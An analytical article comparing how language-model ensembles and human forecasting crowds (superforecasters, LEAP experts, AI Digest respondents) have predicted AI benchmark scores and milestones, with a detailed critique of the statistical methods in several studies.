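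Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, got a more favourable result with three models that estimated people's weights, objects' weights and product prices from photographs. They asked each model once at temperature zero, and the median of the three answers was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. For the two kinds of weight, they also collected 75 answers per model at various temperatures, but including these brought no significant improvement. In one example, the models erred in different directions, with two guessing too low and the third too high. A single model sometimes did better than the median, but no model was the best on every task.

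These tasks had definite answers and involved no forecasting. In the most relevant forecasting experiment, Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic found that Grok 4 was the hardest of five models to replace. Their best combination had two forecasts from Mantic's specially trained model, one each from Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none from Kimi K2.5.

With unequal weights, combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the trained model gained about 2.7. The research for each question was done in advance and fixed in the prompt, so differences in how the models judged the evidence probably mattered more than differences in what they found. All five models had similar accuracy, so diversity could strongly affect which team was best.

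Under this scoring rule, one lucky forecast could account for Grok 4's whole contribution to the team. Leaving Grok 4 out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points per question. Suppose that on a single question the other four models each gave the actual outcome a 5% chance and Grok 4 gave it 80%. Including Grok 4 would raise the team's forecast from 5% to 20%, which would add 200 points to its score on that question, or about 1.8 points per question when averaged over all 113. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have to choose the team on one set of questions and test it on another.

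### Choosing models by how they reason

Chetlapalli and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their team of models without looking at any forecasts. They gave 25 models 350 questions on subjects such as mathematics, planning and computer code, and converted each model's written reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. They then sorted the models into three groups by how similar their reasoning was and chose the most typical model from each: GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 2.5 72B.

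This is the trio that beat the full vote by a single yes-or-no question. It also led narrowly on a second test, which included rankings and lists, scoring 0.302 to the full vote's 0.296. About a third of the trio's answers on that test depended on how the researchers broke ties, and the choice of tie-breaking method could change its score by up to 0.05, far more than its 0.006 lead.

Choosing the most dissimilar models worked worse, perhaps because a model can differ from the others by reasoning badly. A team of twelve, the four least similar models from each group, scored 0.272 on the second test, below 947 of 1,000 random teams with four models from each group. It also got two fewer yes-or-no questions right than the full vote.

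Chetlapalli and colleagues then compared 498 possible teams. On the test with lists and rankings, teams whose members reasoned more differently tended to score higher than other teams of similar size, but the correlation was only 0.21. On the yes-or-no questions there was no relationship. Picking a team for its variety did not reliably beat picking one at random. Variety in reasoning is therefore a weak basis for choosing models to make yes-or-no forecasts of AI milestones.

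### Giving each member different evidence

An organiser can give copies of one model different documents instead of looking for models that reason differently. Li and colleagues collected up to 20 documents for each of 250 Polymarket questions. They gave the most relevant half to all three copies of GPT-5.4 mini and divided the rest so that each copy had documents the others lacked. The copies made forecasts, exchanged written arguments along with the documents they cited, and forecast again, without seeing one another's probabilities at any point.

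A simple model explains why this might work. Suppose a fraction $w$ of an agent's reading is shared, and its error is $w$ times an error from the shared documents plus $1-w$ times an error from its own. If the two kinds of error are independent and equally large, the correlation between two agents' errors is

$$\frac{w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}.$$

This is 1 when they share everything, 0.5 when they share half and 0.16 when they share 30%. In practice, accuracy was about the same whether the copies shared 30%, 50% or 70% of the documents. Li and colleagues attribute this to the copies passing their private documents to each other during discussion. The copies also had the same training, however the documents were divided.

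The full system's Brier score was 13% better than the best rival method's on the Polymarket questions, and 18% better on 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX. Part of this lead came from a final correction that pulled the system's forecasts towards 30%. The rivals' forecasts did not get this correction in the main comparison. When the researchers applied it to the best rival, an ordinary debate in which every copy reads everything, the lead on the Polymarket questions shrank to about 5%. The table shows Brier scores before the correction.

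| Set-up | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, copies see arguments and probabilities | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Same documents, copies see arguments only | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| Partly separate documents, arguments only | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| Always forecasting the actual share of Yes answers | 0.178 | 0.229 |

On the Polymarket questions, hiding the probabilities produced the whole improvement, and separating the documents added nothing. On FutureX, the reverse was true. Both measures take little effort, so an organiser could use them together, but the experiment doesn't show which is more useful or when.

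The last row shows that the nine rival methods set a low standard. A forecaster who knew only how often the answer was Yes would have beaten all of them on both sets of questions, though nobody would know that share exactly in advance. The experiment also used a single cheap model for all the main comparisons, so it doesn't show how much separate evidence would add to an ensemble of strong and varied models.

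### Letting models discuss their forecasts

The Good Judgment Project's teams did better than people working alone, partly because members exchanged evidence. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether discussion also helps language models, using 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Groups of three models made forecasts, read one another's probabilities and reasons, and revised once. Some groups had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one model. The table shows the logarithmic score of the median forecast, with the score's sign reversed so that lower is better.

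| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, separate information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| One model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| One model, separate information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Discussion improved the mixed groups by about 4% and did not help the copies. A second try alone probably does not explain the mixed groups' gain, because the copies had one too. But only one of the four results is significant, and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for four tests. Before discussion, the mixed groups with the same information already led the copies by 0.024, about as much as they then gained from discussion.

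Schneider and Schramm had expected discussion to help most when each model held separate information. They couldn't properly test this, because the information, short summaries of comments by Metaculus forecasters, did not significantly improve the models' forecasts. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' FutureX result, since separate evidence can help only if it is informative.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested discussion with models from three families on estimating numbers from images, reviewing machine-learning papers, detecting hidden malicious behaviour by an AI agent, and forecasting sport. In all four tasks, discussion reduced the group's error by more than averaging independent answers did. They also identify diversity as one cause of the improvement, which fits Schneider and Schramm's experiment, where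 identical copies did not improve.

Copies of a model that debate each other can become more alike without becoming more accurate. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the error shared by all its members almost unchanged. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much. An organiser who saw only the final answers might mistake their near-unanimity for strong evidence. Recording each model's forecast before the debate is a simple way to keep the original disagreement visible.

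## How well human crowds have forecast AI milestones

Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting events such as elections, wars and treaties. The choice between a human panel and language models for questions about AI also depends on how well people forecast AI. Three projects now have enough results for a rough assessment: a 2022 tournament, a one-year survey and the LEAP panel. AI usually improved faster than the typical forecaster expected, and superforecasters, experts and the public mostly made the same mistake.

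### A tournament held just before ChatGPT

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The tournament ended the month before ChatGPT was released. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and those 38 covered weapons and climate technology as well as AI.

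Four of the AI questions concerned well-known tests. Three were about MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of comprehension of long passages. The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

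| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' squared error was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have had an error of 0.25. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH.

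The tournament's forecasters expected too much of climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both hydrogen and AI, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI.

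Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, so much of the individual error was noise. But individuals did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was possibly a little better than the no-change rule and no better than the trend rule. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored both rules, so this result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted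 the AI scores.

### A year ahead, with a more optimistic crowd

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast, about a year ahead, the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the 421 responses. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, and the respondents were young and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

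The aggregate is the median of the individual median forecasts. The last column of the table shows the rise implied by the median forecast as a percentage of the actual rise, so 100% would be a perfect forecast.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
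| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 661% |

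The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath look very accurate, but both had some luck. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models of the time might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best known score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% too low and the median made afterwards was around 10% too high, so combining the two groups cancelled most of the error.

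Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen people who explained their forecasts. Some expected the tasks to stay hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three questions resolved Yes, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. Many respondents gave the weapons question a low probability because they doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat. But the question could also resolve Yes if a model gave useful help to someone with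 basic training, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 did so.

Respondents' largest error in dollar terms was on revenue, and an outdated starting figure explains only part of it. The $4.7 billion total they saw included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

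About a third of respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, compared with 58% for revenue. So this crowd estimated its uncertainty about benchmark scores well, at least that year, but was overconfident about revenue.

People with the shortest timelines gave higher benchmark forecasts than everyone else but were about equally accurate, even in a year of fast progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff, who are known for expecting rapid progress, forecast Cybench results particularly well. Some of them did less well on RE-Bench or SWE-bench because they expected too much progress.

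### The expert panel's first results

LEAP has the most prominent forecasters of the three projects, but it began only in 2025, and most of its questions run to 2027 or later. In one of the few questions whose date has passed, participants forecast the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025. Murphy and colleagues report median forecasts of 31% for experts and 27% for the public, with superforecasters close to the experts. The actual best score was 40.7%.

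LEAP's experts answered in the summer of 2025, months after the AI Digest crowd, and did worse, although they expected substantial progress. LEAP had told them that the best score so far was 19%, as measured by Epoch AI, and they forecast a rise of 12 points by the end of the year. The AI Digest respondents who answered after the o3 announcement had started from OpenAI's internal test result of about 24%. Epoch AI, whose tests settled both questions, later measured o3 at only about 19%, so the earlier crowd was helped by a starting point that was too high.

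When Murphy and colleagues published their results on 10 November, the top score was 29% and the experts' forecast looked almost exact. The score then rose by nearly 12 points in seven weeks. Benchmark records tend to change when a company releases a model, so a forecast can look excellent or poor depending on whether its deadline falls before or after a release.

The panel's fourth survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 had a score of 33%, which matched the 2030 forecast. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the jump was a difference of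 only a few problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous best models had each solved one and had solved three between them.

In the eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast AI models' time horizon, which is how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The record estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports.

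As a group, the experts seem to have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Their median forecasts had the horizon more than doubling in the last eight months of that year, but not reaching eight hours, a little over one further doubling, until 2030. These medians come from separate questions, so few panellists may have held exactly this pair of views. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037.

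Experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel now expect AI to be more important than they did in the first survey. In the first and eighth surveys, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. The superforecasters had been more cautious than the experts but have nearly caught up, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. LEAP will never score the importance question because the answer is a matter of opinion, so the change is not evidence of how accurate the panel is.

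### The Millennium Prize forecast after one year

In LEAP's second survey, which closed on 15 September 2025, the median expert forecast that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 51 weeks after the survey closed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven problems. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and confirmed it.

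Judged by the mathematics, an event that the median expert gave a 10% chance of happening within about two years happened within one, and then happened again. Three quarters of the experts had given it a chance of 20% or less, and nine tenths had given it less than 45%. LEAP found that superforecasters and the public broadly agreed with the experts. Metaculus (2024) has a stricter question open, which requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. In mid-2026, the median date among 17 forecasters on that question was December 2035.

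The 10% partly reflects the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules as well as views about the mathematics. Many of the panellists who gave low probabilities cited the institute's two-year wait, which all but rules out a Yes by 2027. The survey's wording is a little looser than the prize rules. It asks for "credible reports" from the institute that someone has found a solution, so an early endorsement might count, but none seems imminent. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute does not regard a computer check as sufficient. Mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it, which may take a long time because it is 17 million lines long.

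The 2030 forecast is harder to excuse, because the question could still resolve Yes by then despite the two-year wait. Forecasters who gave low probabilities often cited the historical record of one problem solved in 25 years. If that rate of 4% a year stayed constant, the chance of a solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The first two figures nearly match the experts' medians. This may be a coincidence, but it means that, until 2030, the typical expert expected AI to solve these problems about as often as people had.

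Panellists with high forecasts relied on other evidence. Many cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and expected to do so in 12 to 18 months. Panellists with low forecasts tended to ignore his statement or dismiss it as corporate talk. He was right about the problem, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes, but he named the wrong company and his prediction was about two months early.

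### Noise, shared bias or one surprise

Averaging could have reduced the error of the Millennium forecasts only slightly. LEAP's published percentiles imply a mean forecast of roughly 16% for 2027, with a variance of about 0.03 among the forecasts. If we count the event as having happened, the experts' average squared error was about 0.73 and the mean forecast's was 0.70, so averaging removed only the 0.03 that came from disagreement.

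That doesn't prove that the experts were biased. Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, and when one does, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction. One question isn't enough to tell bad luck from a shared bias. If forecasters are biased, they should keep missing in the same direction on new questions, even after they have seen the earlier results.

Human crowds' errors in forecasting AI milestones have largely been in the same direction. Experts and superforecasters gave forecasts that were too low in the contests of 2021 to 2023, in the 2022 tournament and on FrontierMath in 2025. They knew the latest scores each time they answered, so the later misses were at least partly new errors. On FrontierMath, at least three quarters of LEAP's experts had central forecasts below the outcome. If their errors had been independent noise around the right answer, about half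 of those forecasts would have been above it.

Two considerations weaken the case that human crowds are biased toward underestimating AI. The AI Digest crowd was close on several benchmarks and too high on SWE-bench, so not all human crowds underestimate AI. Underestimates are also overrepresented in the record, because fast progress settles questions early. A forecast that AI will reach some score by 2030 can prove too low within weeks, as the LiveCodeBench forecast did, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. The olympiad, time-horizon and Millennium results all have this problem. The fairest evidence comes from questions about a score on a fixed date that has passed. On those, forecasters were too low on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in the tournament, on FrontierMath in LEAP and on four of the five AI Digest benchmarks, though two of those four misses were tiny.

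Experts and superforecasters therefore probably share a bias towards predicting slow progress, but its size is uncertain. The bias doesn't extend to every question related to AI. The AI Digest crowd underestimated revenue by nearly half but overestimated public concern about technology threefold.

The median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. On questions where LEAP asked for a range as well as a best guess, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation in forecasts to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. Combining all the experts' ranges into one distribution would give a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. On FrontierMath, the outcome of 40.7% was well above the central forecast but just below the median expert's upper quartile of 41.3%, and few experts would have called it impossible.

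### When there is a trend to extend

The better forecasts were about a year ahead, on benchmarks that had a recent score and on which models were already making steady progress. A forecaster could get close to the right answer on SWE-bench or OSWorld by estimating how much of the remaining gap a year of work would close. By contrast, forecasters in the 2022 tournament had to look nearly three years ahead, over a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

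A visible trend doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, though. Many people didn't use the Cybench trend. People did use the revenue trend, but revenue then grew faster than it implied. Respondents to LEAP's FrontierMath question disagreed about what the trend implied. Some pointed out that the best MATH score had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and expected FrontierMath to follow. Others thought that the fastest progress was over, or that language models were the wrong kind of system for advanced mathematics.

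A Millennium problem has no intermediate scores, and progress may not be visible until someone solves it. In August 2026, after Claude had produced a new result about prime numbers, Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a reasonable reading of the published mathematics, but the proof came three months later. The Navier–Stokes solution came with even less warning. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a model that had been in training only since 28 August. On 1 September the company started its agents on the problem, and they had a proof about 88 hours after the first ones began.

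Panellists with high Millennium forecasts cited the olympiad gold medals and the rise in FrontierMath scores as indirect evidence. Their opponents replied that olympiad problems need only known techniques and an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career, and that models still solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Both descriptions were accurate in September 2025. The two sides disagreed about whether progress on easier problems would carry over to much harder ones, which data on the easier problems could not settle in advance.

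### Few separate tests

A single new model can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. The o3 announcement raised the best reported score from 55% to about 72% on SWE-bench and from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld generally correlate with their scores on the other three benchmarks in the survey, perhaps because all five partly measure the same underlying ability. A forecaster who misjudged that ability would have erred in the same direction on most of them.

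The misses in the 2022 tournament are less conclusive than they look, because the four results may have been correlated. The estimates here treat each forecast probability as the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts', which would show that the forecasts were badly wrong. But if all four depended on one overall pace of AI progress, so that an early olympiad gold always came with the high benchmark scores, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. With an 8.6% chance of such a surprise, the experts may simply have been unlucky.

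The formula for the effective number of forecasters also applies to questions. If the surprises on five benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.7 independent tests. The correlation is unknown and probably varies with how similar the benchmarks are, but it would have to be very low for five benchmarks in one year to count as five tests. The two Millennium solutions are also not two independent surprises, since they came 73 days apart after a single solution in the previous 26 years.

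Surveys in different years provide more information than extra questions in the same year, because each survey starts from a new set of known scores. LEAP plans to repeat some of its questions annually, partly for this reason. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament is due to resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

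## What language models get right and wrong about AI progress

Human crowds have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Replacing them with an LLM ensemble would correct this error only if the models do not share it. Models are fairly good at estimating how well an existing AI system will do on a test. It is much less clear whether they can predict when a future system will arrive, partly because the largest study of the question has a flaw that would make almost any forecaster's predictions look too late.

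### Estimating what an existing system scores

*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) gave three recent models the name of an AI system, a few public facts about it and eight sample questions from a benchmark. Each model estimated what share of the benchmark's questions the system would answer correctly. The estimates ranked 77% to 80% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 64% for assuming that the newer system is always better.

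Most of this ability comes from recognising the systems' names. In a second test, Claude Opus 5.5 ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly when it saw only the names and some sample questions. Adding the developer, release date and settings raised that to 82.0%.

The models' advantage may come largely from reputations in their training data, because it shrinks for anything newer than those data. GPT-4.1, whose training data end in June 2024, beat the newer-is-better rule by 21 percentage points on systems from before that date but lost to it by 4 points on later ones. Opus 5.5 still beat the rule by 8 points on systems released after its own cutoff, but only because it ranked systems from Anthropic and OpenAI above those from other developers. Among the Anthropic and OpenAI systems, it did no better than the rule. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, its lead was 2 points, which could easily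 be due to chance.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 predict the score of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 100, from a description of a test that left out its name and any results. GPT-5 missed by an average of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, and by 14.8 points on results from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended, so memory probably doesn't explain its accuracy. Guessing the average score every time would have missed by 21.4 points in the first period and 23.0 in the second. The smaller Qwen3-32B missed by 19.6 points in both periods, only a little better than guessing the average.

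An error of 15 points is large for forecasting milestones. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 26 points in 2025, so a 15-point error amounts to more than half a year's progress. GPT-5 was more useful for predicting which of two versions of a test would be harder, especially when the difference turned out to be large.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Models can also try to predict whether a change to an AI system will improve it. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 288 ideas that language models had proposed for eight machine-learning tasks. For one task, Claude Fable 5.1 suggested averaging a program's predictions with those of a second program, which cut the error score from 0.432 to 0.361. The researchers ran every idea, then showed five models the original code, its score and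 the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.49$). GPT-6 Astra had an $R^2$ of 0.38, and two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, had 0.18 and 0.13. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

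Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, the best model had typically predicted a change of 1.2 and the worst 0.5. A model that underestimates individual improvements might also underestimate their combined effect on AI progress.

But the comparison starts from the outcome, and that makes any imperfect forecaster look too cautious. The biggest changes are partly flukes, so even an ideal forecaster would have predicted something smaller. Someone using the forecasts needs the opposite comparison, which is how big the change was, on average, when the model predicted one of a given size. Two straight-line fits describe these comparisons, one of predictions against outcomes and one of outcomes against predictions, and their slopes are related by

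$$\text{slope}_{\text{prediction on outcome}} \times \text{slope}_{\text{outcome on prediction}} = R^2.$$

For Opus 5.5, the first slope was 0.61, so the second is $0.49/0.61 = 0.8$. When it predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. For the other four models, the average was between 0.6 and 0.7. By this measure, the models predicted changes that were too large, so the experiment provides no evidence that they underestimate progress.

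### Whether and when an advance will arrive

The largest study of models' forecasts of scientific progress is CUSP, which Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026, including 1,141 in AI, and turned them into questions for six models. These included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some much older models. The main results cover only events after each model's training cutoff.

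The models were good at predicting how an advance would come about. When asked which of four technical approaches had worked, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time overall and 82% of the time for advances in AI. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

The six models did no better than chance at judging whether an advance would happen by a given date, answering correctly 45% to 53% of the time. Slightly under half of the statements in this test were true, such as one that a method would block electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels with a film one micrometre thick by October 2025. The rest were altered versions meant to be false, for example with 75 decibels instead of 70. GPT-5.4 hardly distinguished between the two, answering Yes to 64% of the true statements and 60% of the altered ones.

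Nobody should expect a forecaster to do well on such pairs, since no evidence from before the experiment would separate 70 decibels from 75. The questions were difficult even with hindsight, as GPT-5.4 got only 60% right when Wu and colleagues let it search the whole web, including pages published after the event. Some of the answers used for scoring may also be wrong. The checks on altered statements established that the original paper did not support them, but did not rule out that another research team had achieved the stated results.

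The six models averaged 50% accuracy on AI statements, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 60%. Judging by the study's counts for its AI sources, roughly 64% of these statements had been altered, so always answering No would have beaten every model. The models did better on AI benchmarks, the sub-topic most relevant to milestones, averaging 64%, though on only about 59 questions.

An ensemble might have removed some of the models' errors on these questions, because the models were not all biased in the same direction. Llama 3.3 answered Yes to more than nine in ten statements, true or altered, while GPT-OSS answered Yes to about one in five. Averaging their answers would partly cancel these opposite biases, but it could not add knowledge that neither model had.

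When Wu and colleagues asked for dates instead, all six models tended to predict dates that were too late. The table shows how late their predictions were.

| Model | Training data end | Average lateness, months | Median lateness, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 4.9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 12.6 | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 15.7 | 10 |
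| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 25.6 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 35.9 | 26 |

Wu and colleagues score each prediction as $e^{-0.1d}$, where $d$ is the number of months by which it misses in either direction, so a perfect prediction scores 1. The models averaged 0.46 on AI and between 0.19 and 0.29 in every other field. They dated AI advances better than any others, but still not well, since a forecaster who was always eight months out would score about 0.45. Wu and colleagues don't give the average lateness for AI alone.

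Llama's predictions cluster around the middle of 2025, which happened to be close to many of the real dates, so its small error is probably not a sign of insight.

### Why an unbiased forecaster would also look late

CUSP includes only advances that had already happened, so its date questions can make reasonable forecasts look too late. Suppose there are 100 possible advances, each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 48 months. Ana knows only this, so she predicts month 24 for all of them, which is the best single guess. After 12 months, researchers collect the 25 advances that have arrived. These arrived in month 6 on average, so Ana's predictions look late for all 25, by an average of 18 months.

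She has no bias, because her errors cancel. Her predictions for the first 25 advances were 18 months too late on average. The other 75 will arrive in month 30 on average, so her predictions for them will be six months too early, and $25 \times 18 = 75 \times 6$. But researchers who stop collecting data after a year will see only the 25 advances she predicted too late.

The problem is severe for GPT-5.4 because its test covers only the seven months from September 2025 to March 2026. Any date it gave after March 2026 counted as late, however reasonable, and it had little room to be early. An average lateness of 9.5 months is therefore weak evidence of a bias towards predicting slow progress.

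Wu and colleagues compare the models with a rule that always predicts the average date of the events in the test. On GPT-5.4's events, the rule scored 0.86 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.27. But the rule relies on the dates of the events, which no forecaster could have known in advance, so its score mainly reflects how narrow the seven-month window was.

Some of the lateness could still be real. To find out how much, researchers would need to list possible advances beforehand, ask for predicted dates, and then count the advances that never arrived as well as those that did.

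### Forecasts of scores that nobody knew yet

A smaller part of CUSP avoids this problem. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave the same six models the best scores so far on several AI benchmarks and asked them to forecast the best scores at later dates. These forecasts could turn out too high or too low. They did not use the forecasts to measure accuracy because the outcomes were unknown, but some scores have come out since.

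The most informative forecasting questions concern Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The best score by a model with tools was 64.7%. According to an online summary, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the tools included web search and running code, and the testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam. The table shows the models' forecasts of this score.

| Model | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
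|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.5% | 72% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS | 75% | 73% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 72% | 78% |
| Median | 71% | 72.5% | 78% |

For several months the forecasts looked too high. A June table from R&D World (2026) gives Claude Mythos 5 a score of 64.5%, slightly below the April record. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, according to Anthropic figures that the software company Vellum reproduced. If no other system did better by the end of October, all six October forecasts were too high, by 3 to 10 points.

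Then, on 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. That is higher than five of the six forecasts for October and four of the six for April 2027. The models' median forecast for October was about six points above the September score and three points below the November one, so whether it looks too high or too low depends on whether this one release is counted. LEAP's FrontierMath forecast was similarly sensitive to timing.

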